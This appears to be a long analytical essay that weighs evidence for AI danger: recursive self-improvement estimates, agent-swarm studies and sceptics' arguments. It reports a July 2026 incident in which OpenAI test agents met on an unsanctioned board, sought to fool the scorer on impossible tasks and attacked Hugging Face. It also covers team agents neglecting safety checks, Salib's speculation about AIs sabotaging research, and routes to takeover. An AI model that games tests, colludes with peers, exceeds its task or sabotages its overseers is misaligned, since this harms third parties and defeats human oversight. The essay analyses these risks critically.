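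To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI did not clearly make engineers more productive early in that period, but in an April 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have compounded to about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

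I would be a mistake to lean hard on that "not yet".

The fourfold benefit is the staff's own estimate and is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. But in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms across the whole development process improve tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which 9% would exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Better measurements may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

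A loop that crosses the threshold can drop back below it. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. The run becomes almost twice as efficient, but further gains must then come mostly from the other process. Some software also has a natural limit, since code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only improve by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and say one could end because of shortages of computing power for experiments, good data or human research judgement, among other things.

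Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same threshold by treating AI development like an epidemic, with a reproduction number:

R = χG / σ

G, which Burtsev writes as a, is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. With constant values and no delay between cycles, Burtsev's equation reduces to the S^(a − b) model, with χG as a and σ as b. R is then 1.2 in the first worked example and 0.8 in the second.

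The formula doesn't include the speed of progress. More money, chips or staff can make a company faster without changing R, while a company whose R has just passed 1 may appear to be making ordinary progress. Burtsev therefore calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a self-amplifying loop. METR also studied only one company, and in Burtsev's model, studying one company could miss the loop. If improvements spread easily between companies, R can be above 1 for the industry as a whole while it is below 1 for every company in it.

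Burtsev's simulations illustrate why sceptics can't dismiss AI's help with research just by showing that R is below 1. Without any feedback, the model reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback so weak that R never reaches 1, those times fall to about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback, they fall to 4.5 and just under 5 years. These aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate different behaviours and nobody has measured the real ones.

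### Extending the trend line

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read METR's report as confirming a grim picture. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He also reports a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

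Mowshowitz does state a bridging premise: METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This premise rests on METR's judgement, and Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica's account of the same finding covers only the next year. The absence of visible obstacles over such a short period is weak evidence that a exceeds b. When a is 0.4, each doubling of S slows growth by only about 7%, which would be hard to spot in a noisy index. Todd's trend is evidence about automation, but full automation is compatible with both columns of the table.

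It can still be reasonable to have shortened one's forecasts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and a figure near 2 is a large surprise for anyone with similar expectations. The figure makes strong AI contributions to research more likely, and an explosion requires these, so it raises the chance of an explosion. Mowshowitz also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, but the post's opening summary says that self-improvement this fast would probably kill everyone. METR's numbers don't support that claim, which depends on other claims about superintelligence and control.

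### From AI research to everything else

An explosion in AI research ability might also occur without similar gains in other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. They think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, and that it would be concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. The argument that this acceleration would lead to superintelligence needs the further premise that gains in AI research spread to nearly everything else.

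The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, states this premise and defends it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Yet it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. Patel gives three reasons to expect narrow progress in AI research to produce general progress again:

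- AI research has many checkable measures of general ability. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and another is how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.
- Learning algorithms carry over. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for general text and images.
- Better data comes mostly from work that AI researchers can do without other expertise. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress than architecture did, and the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic text.

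Patel takes up an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed is most of the work of building AGI. Patel's second reason is the best answer because it rests on past evidence, since researchers did not need a separate measure for every skill that transformers turned out to have. The third reason is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering training text gives a one-time boost, though they think the data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, and AI could help produce it.

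Patel's forecast also requires a large speed-up. AI researchers would have to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would have to be six times as fast, which is three times the speed-up METR estimates. In the simple model with a = 0.6, that requires about twenty times the research effort.

Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the gains will spread. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a response to both METR and Patel's original essay, Salvaggio (2026) traces much of the recent improvement to a training method that rewards models for answers a computer can verify. Computers can verify code, so Salvaggio accepts that the gains in coding are real, but argues that they don't show models are also getting better at the other things they would need in order to improve themselves. This is a correct criticism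 of anyone who argues directly from benchmark scores to an explosion, and the premise Salvaggio questions is the one Patel tries to supply.

Salvaggio's conclusion also depends on a premise, which the essay states, that a self-improving system needs varied input. Many copies of one model share the same training, and Salvaggio compares them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026.

 

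Its researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, gave the questions to AI agents, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and abandoning an approach that had failed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) covers only two case studies and cautions that its results may not clarify the wider debate about accelerating AI research. The evidence also does not fully support Salvaggio's conclusion, because the agents worked alone. Their failures are evidence against AI developing its successors without people. They are weaker evidence against improvements compounding with people involved, although human judgement might then become the bottleneck.

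An experiment by the company Weco AI found that some gains do transfer. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a research agent proposed 99 rewrites of an agent's code over eight days, while the underlying language models stayed fixed. The system kept seven, each of which had raised the agent's score on hidden data. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, all four have numerical scores, so the result supports transfer from some checkable tasks to others but does not address Salvaggio's doubt about open-ended research.

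Srikanth and colleagues also tried something close to a direct test of compounding. They had one of the improved agents propose the rewrites, to see whether it was better at finding improvements than the human-built agent that had proposed them before. It found further improvements, but the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much, so they could not tell whether it was better.

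## From incidents with agent swarms to AI danger in general

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart joined forces and attacked another company's computers. By September, news outlets were explaining to their readers what a "swarm" of AI agents is and whether it threatens humanity. People use the word to make at least three claims:

1. Many agents can achieve more than one.
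2. Groups of agents fail in ways that single agents don't.
3. Swarms are a route to loss of control.

The July incident gives some support to each of these claims, so an argument can easily shift from one to another. But evidence for one claim can count against another. If a group of agents can't manage a shared calendar, that is a group failure, but also a reason to doubt that the group could outwit anyone.

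The word also covers two different kinds of group. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (Newport, 2026) describes the kind found in popular coding tools, where a program splits a job into steps and sends each step to a language model with its own short prompt. Newport prefers to call this "a prompt management strategy". On 1 September, Newport added a note admitting that the description gave the wrong impression of the July attack. Nobody had designed the group involved in that attack, and its members found each other.

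### What METR found, and what it left open

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

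They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. An unintended flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they wanted a passing score anyway. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

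METR thinks the group reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. That supports the claim that many agents can do more than one agent can, but the support is quite limited. During the period METR studied, the group never found the general-purpose cheat it was looking for, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

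The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Generalising from the July incident to agent swarms requires answers to those questions. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of a single research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent and never intended to release.

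### From the attack to the headlines

CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) opens by calling the risk from swarms "central" to the dire warnings about AI's danger to humanity. This treats one route to danger as the whole case, though arguments about misuse or a single power-seeking system don't involve swarms. The explainer then says roughly 1,200 agents carried out the hack and hid their tracks from human researchers. METR's figure for the attack itself is about 700. In the agent reasoning METR examined, the goal of any proposed tampering with records was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

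The difference in motive matters more than the difference in numbers. An agent that deceives its overseers is much closer to escaping control than one that deceives a grading program to cheat on a test, though false records could mislead people whatever the agent's motive. CBS News opens by asking whether swarms are a genuine threat to humanity, without asserting that they are, but the description of the hack makes the threat seem better supported than it is.

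Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents, does conclude in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that large swarms should be outlawed. The essay gives a bridging premise, that agents need a human in the loop and people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Because it states this premise, the argument from July's events to large swarms passes the three-part test, whether or not the premise is true.

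Two other steps in the essay are weaker. Davenport says the potential for mischief seems to rise with the number of agents, but also describes about 10,000 OpenAI agents solving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The complaint about those agents is that OpenAI couldn't rule out that they had drawn on a human researcher's data, which is much milder than a break-in by a group less than an eighth of the size. The essay also blames swarms for "the problems we are having with AI going off the rails" in general, but the incidents it lists all involve agents, so they can't establish that. Davenport calls the point obvious and offers no premise connecting agents to AI problems in general, so this is a scope shift.

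*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Ben Bariach and Harry Law, 2026), an essay in *Noema* magazine, starts with a parable. A hundred fishing boats hear that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with all the fish. Bariach and Law expect agents from different developers to face the same problem, with no law or reputation to restrain the greedy ones. They define "unruly swarms" as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that cannot be predicted by aligning each agent individually.

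The essay then moves to AI in general, saying that AI safety is "increasingly a question of complex systems". Its reasons are that aligned agents don't necessarily make an aligned collective, and that any shared environment will contain some agents that aren't aligned. Both are plausible, and the essay still calls training safe agents essential. But the July attack illustrates the parable poorly, because the boats compete and have different values, whereas the agents in July were mostly copies of one model and cooperated far too well.

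Morris (2026) interprets the same incident differently in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, whose summary line suggests that rogue agents "may be forming tribes, not swarms" and calls this a new governance threat. The word "tribe" implies loyalty that lasts beyond the task. METR found agents inclined to help their peers, but its evidence covers less than a week and one kind of task.

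### Comparing groups with single agents

Controlled studies are better evidence than incidents for the claim that groups of agents fail in ways that single agents don't, because researchers can give the same work to one agent and to several. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and report that the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on alignment.

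Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. They compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in the exercise is fatal if missed. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. In a second task, building a news recommender, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

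The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So the results don't support the claim that swarms get more dangerous as AI improves, or the claim that they get safer.

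On the sepsis task, the main cause was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test all of it, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across the models. But on the recommender task, diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

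The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their team of nine was within Davenport's limit of "fewer than ten". Their result shows that a small group can fail as a group, but it doesn't refute Davenport, who wants a person watching, because nobody was watching these teams.

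The agents in that study all shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something limited, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In every setting, a single coordinator acting for all the users did better on average than a team of separate agents.

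In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Larger teams mostly did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, agents placed shared food orders or bookings, and often committed to one before reading a message that asked for something different.

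Some of these failures were easy to fix. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time at finding urgent patients a slot and rebooking whoever they displaced. More explicit instructions raised that to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the coordinator had not received those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that well-instructed teams outperform a coordinator.

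Groups can also fail because their members think alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told 50 GPT agents that others might follow a tip about which road to take. Nearly all of the agents took the same road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With one model, giving each agent a different number to look at raised the average number completed from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12.

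The studies are strong evidence that good behaviour by one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group. But the failures they found are mostly neglect, confusion and herding, whereas in July the agents organised themselves, delegated work and made sacrifices for one another. The studies therefore don't show that failures like the one in July are common, though they weren't designed to test this.

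Paliskara and colleagues nevertheless go from their results to the Hugging Face attack, and then say that miscoordination and conflict between agents carry "a chance of catastrophic risk". They cite an earlier report on multi-agent risks for this claim, but none of their four settings tests it. Their agents stopped taking part as the team grew, which is, if anything, evidence against a takeover by swarm, at least for these models without a leader.

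### Collectives as a source of capability

Genewein and colleagues describe a multi-agent pathway to superintelligence, which is the most ambitious form of the claim that many agents can do more than one. Their estimate of how fast effective compute is growing gives a reason to expect very large collectives. If that rate holds for a decade, effective compute will increase 10-billion-fold, and for every copy of an AI that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people.

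Adding more agents may not be enough to make a system more capable. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical agents, and coordination made agents less accurate on sequential tasks. The Navier–Stokes result is a strong counterexample.

Even if the pathway works, the collective's capability wouldn't by itself mean loss of control, because people might still be able to direct or stop it, just as funders can close a research institute. Shen and colleagues measured effectiveness and alignment separately, and a team could have scored well on both, so their results don't show that capability leads to loss of control.

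Davenport's premise about human attention is the right kind of claim to fill that gap. If people can't follow what a large group of agents is doing, adding agents weakens control as it increases capability. METR's experience partly supports this. Its investigators had to use AI agents to read many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they say the work would have been infeasible in the time available without that help, but the agents made errors that went uncaught for some time. This is evidence about how hard it is to reconstruct the actions of a thousand agents afterwards. Spotting that supposedly isolated agents are communicating could be much easier, and might have been enough in July.

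### What one incident can establish

A single case can refute a claim that something can't happen. Before July, someone could have argued that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate, or that they would refuse to join an attack they recognised as wrong. Neither claim now holds as a general rule. But one case doesn't show how often such things happen, and even the count in this case is hard to interpret. The 1,200 agents involved were a small fraction of the tens of thousands launched, but nearly all of those already on the board when the attack began took part.

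The better argument for generalising is that the conditions may recur. Companies run many copies of one model on shared systems, some tasks turn out to be impossible, and agents that can exchange information can share ways to cheat as easily as solutions. There is already some evidence of recurrence. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. Davenport lists further intrusions by OpenAI agents into a software-sharing site, a German programming site and Australian government websites.

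This supports the fairly specific generalisation that persistent agents that share a channel and an unreachable goal may work together to get around the rules. It doesn't show that the number of agents is the cause. Researchers could test the generalisation by running the same model with the same channel but solvable tasks, and then with impossible tasks but no channel.

One of the investigators went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If the warning is about loss of control, it depends on more than July's conditions recurring. Future agents would also have to pursue a goal that conflicts with human control more deeply than a test score does, and people would have to be unable to stop them. In July, activity on the board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off their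 access on the 13th. But OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems over the following six days, which METR did not investigate.

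## From doubts about one route to doubts about all danger

Sceptics who find a weakness in one route to disaster sometimes dismiss the danger as a whole. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks said they were based on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, outrun its rivals and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another and were starting to specialise.

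The full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is more careful than its opening. Sacks calls recent progress strong, says the situation "could change", and concludes only that AI capabilities are more decentralised than many people predicted. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) drew a similarly narrow conclusion from the post, that the fear of one model dominating all others now looked far-fetched.

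Sacks also states a bridging premise, that the people warning about AI depend on a rapid take-off, so by the three-part test the post's first step isn't a scope shift. But the premise is true of only some of those people. Others worry about misuse, which decentralisation may make worse. Sacks expected open-source models to provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which would help people who want to build weapons as well as people who want to build businesses. The economist Tyler Cowen, endorsing the post on Marginal Revolution, left the premise out. Cowen wrote that GPT-5 did not suggest that "the more extreme (whether destructive or utopian) scenarios" were correct, "quite the contrary". Those scenarios include far more than take-off, and Cowen did not explain in the endorsement why one model release should count against all of them.

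The verdict also came early. Companies can leapfrog each other until a self-improving system pulls away, so leapfrogging in 2025 is weak evidence about a take-off forecast for later. Three months before Sacks's post, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and its headline gave 2027 as the forecast's date.

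Critics who replied to the wider disappointment with GPT-5 mostly defended general progress. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* argued that people were overreacting and that OpenAI had botched the launch of a set of models that were mostly the best of their kind. Lovely's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* added that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old rather than with GPT-4. Both points are fair, but Sacks had not denied that AI was improving, and neither point shows that a take-off was coming.

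Later events were awkward for both sides, because AI capabilities rose very fast while the leading companies stayed close together. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Yet according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI was never far behind Anthropic, and its GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Sacks's main observation therefore held up, which suggests that the gap between the leaders is a poor guide to how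 capable they will all become.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a much more detailed case against the same route. The hypothesis is that an intelligence explosion will make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and abruptly change human history. Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that such accelerating growth would last. World population also grew at an accelerating pace for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026.

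Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up the whole process, even if every other part of it speeds up.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
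- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains.

Thorstad then turns to the argument in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Bostrom gets an intelligence explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by pointing out that computing capacity had been doubling about every 18 months, supposedly with constant effort. In the model with exponents a and b, constant growth from constant effort would mean that b = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad replies that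 effort was far from constant. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace by spending far more.

That is a good objection to Bostrom's evidence, but it doesn't rule out the route. With a doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before (18 to the power of 1/21.5 is 1.14). If every doubling in capacity also increased the effective AI research workforce by more than 14%, progress would speed up despite the falling productivity. Thorstad warns that even mild diminishing returns compound over many cycles, but the growth in the workforce would compound too.

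Much then depends on Thorstad's fifth reason, and the evidence on it is mixed. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invites believers to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially and says nobody has. The task lengths that Williams cites are now a candidate, although companies used exponentially more computing to achieve them and task length may not track intelligence. A popular version of the diminishing-returns argument has the same difficulty. Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the more you know, the harder it is to learn more, but the column opens with OpenAI's models going from grade-school mathematics to the Navier–Stokes problem in three years. Progress can speed up even as problems get harder,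 if the effort going into them grows quickly enough.

How much does Thorstad claim to have shown? Early in the paper he says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but the conclusion he argues for is weaker and better supported: it would be inappropriate, for now, to place substantial confidence in it. On catastrophe he is careful. Doubting the explosion undermines the best-known argument for existential risk, which he attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thorstad commends people who build arguments without it, and sets them three hurdles:

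- If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system would come to dominate the world.
- If AI is less powerful, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Even using every nuclear weapon with the aim of killing everyone would probably fall far short.
- If the threat is further away, it is less clear why people should act now and not leave the problem to better-informed successors.

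These are demands for more argument, so Thorstad doesn't shift scope. The third demand is easier to meet now than when he wrote, because it assumes that the danger is distant without an intelligence explosion. Rapid progress by ordinary means would bring it close anyway.

### Salib's doubts about motive

The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, grants almost everything that Thorstad disputes. Self-improvement might be technically easy, Salib says, but an AI able to do it would usually have good reason not to. (Salib allows readers to treat an AI's "wants" and "fears" as metaphors for how it acts.)

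Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, since that is what earned the rewards. It considers training a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The two would then compete for metal, and the successor would win. So the first AI, like people, faces the problem of building something more powerful than itself without knowing what it will value. Researchers have seen an AI learn an unintended goal in practice. They trained it to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys.

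Salib next argues that an AI would hold back if it could see the risk but could not yet align a successor with its own goals. He expects AIs to become able to see the risk first, then to improve AI, and then to solve alignment, because each is harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at around human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

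Commenters on Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum objected that many improvements an AI could make to itself look safe, such as installing faster processors or making copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk but doubted that those would transform what AI can do.

A bigger limitation is that AI companies decide what their systems work on. Claude does research at Anthropic because people assign it that work. Salib's argument applies to AI that chooses to improve itself, and mostly doesn't apply to the assisted and compounding senses of self-improvement. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the pause by building superhuman AI themselves, or by letting millions of human-level copies coordinate. He speculates that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code and damaging their hardware.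 Such secret sabotage might delay superintelligence, but it would already be a serious loss of control.

Salib writes that self-improvement "is not a necessary condition for doom". He thinks his argument should lower estimates of existential risk, but that regulators should redouble their attention to the remaining dangers, some of which he considers comparable in scale to nuclear war or pandemics. The paper is also hard to cite as proof that AI is safe, because its reasoning works only if powerful AI tends to develop goals that threaten its creators, and that tendency is a large part of the case for worrying about AI.

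### Wrong about speed or wrong about direction

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Each combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and change more gradual than believers expect. In his view, they don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks and Salib's about a plateau are both of this kind.

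Being wrong about speed may not be a small mistake, though. Thorstad's first hurdle exists because time lets people respond, and they might manage a danger that arrives over thirty years when they could not manage the same danger arriving in one. Being right about direction also doesn't establish that AI is dangerous, because all three predictions are about what AI will be able to do and how much it will change, not about people losing control. Someone who goes from "directionally correct" to "probably doomed" has shifted scope, as a careless sceptic does.

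Williams also says that he knows of no knockdown argument for scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right and take that into account in collective decisions. This claim about acting under uncertainty holds even for someone who thinks the sceptics are probably correct.

### Three popular arguments

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments common in the press, writing out the premises that newspaper quotations tend to omit. They don't attribute the full versions to any particular critic.

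| Argument | Conclusion | Scenario it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harm AI does today | None |
| Human frailty | Takeover scenarios need few resources, because tackling human error and malice would prevent disaster anyway | Takeover by advanced AI, though the main premise covers every route |
| Checkpoints | People will have chances to stop a superintelligence before it destroys them | Superintelligence only |

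The distraction argument has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, because a real danger can distract people from other real dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence that the distraction is happening. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which doesn't fit the argument.

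The checkpoints argument depends most clearly on one scenario. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one", and in 2016 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could hide copies of itself or become so embedded in power grids that switching it off would be ruinous. They think it more promising to intervene before anyone builds one, but developers would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Even if the checkpoints argument succeeded, it would not address misuse. By 2023 Schmidt himself was warning of an existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

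The frailty argument is broader, since its first premise is that AI can pose an existential risk only through human weakness. If weakness means recklessness or malice, there are possible exceptions, such as researchers who each act sensibly but whose combined results are dangerous. A defender can count their lack of coordination as a weakness too, but then almost any harm from technology comes from weakness, and the advice to reduce human weakness becomes uninformative. Working out which weaknesses matter might require the study of takeover scenarios that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

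### When refuting one route is enough

A sceptic who refutes one route to danger can sometimes dismiss more than that route, for example when the opponent has offered no other. The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, as Thorstad describes it, depends on an intelligence explosion giving one system overwhelming power before anybody can respond. If an opponent offers only this argument and a sceptic shows that no such explosion will happen, the opponent has given no reason to expect a catastrophe.

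Concluding that a catastrophe is *unlikely* requires another premise, for example that disasters on this scale are improbable unless someone provides good evidence for them. That is a sensible default, but it applies only after other arguments have been considered. Joseph Carlsmith, for instance, has argued that AI could pose an existential risk without an intelligence explosion, by gaining power through hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad's refutation doesn't apply to that argument. Whether Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's successors still rely on an explosion is a separate, historical question.

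A sceptic can also attack a step that every route needs, which is turning intelligence into control of the world. In the blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), a programmer whose company makes hardware, writes "You cannot take over the world with tokens" (tokens are the units of text that language models produce). If that is right, it follows that there will be no AI takeover, whether scaling, a swarm or self-improvement produced the AI.

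The premise itself is doubtful. geohot supports it with the delays of the physical world: chips take three months to make, parts arrive wrong, and intelligence doesn't shorten the three weeks a boat takes from China. These delays are better reasons to expect a slow takeover than to expect none, and an AI that could hire, persuade or blackmail people would not have to do the physical work itself. The objection also doesn't rule out misuse, since people would do the physical work in that case. geohot rejects a sudden take-off but still predicts that machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity as a species in the long run.

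### When defenders shrug off every refutation

Defenders of the case for danger can make the reverse mistake and treat each refuted route as if it never mattered. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace an early version of this to the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a technological singularity would come than he was about how, and said the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important". On that view, no discovery about a particular process could count against the conclusion that a singularity will come.

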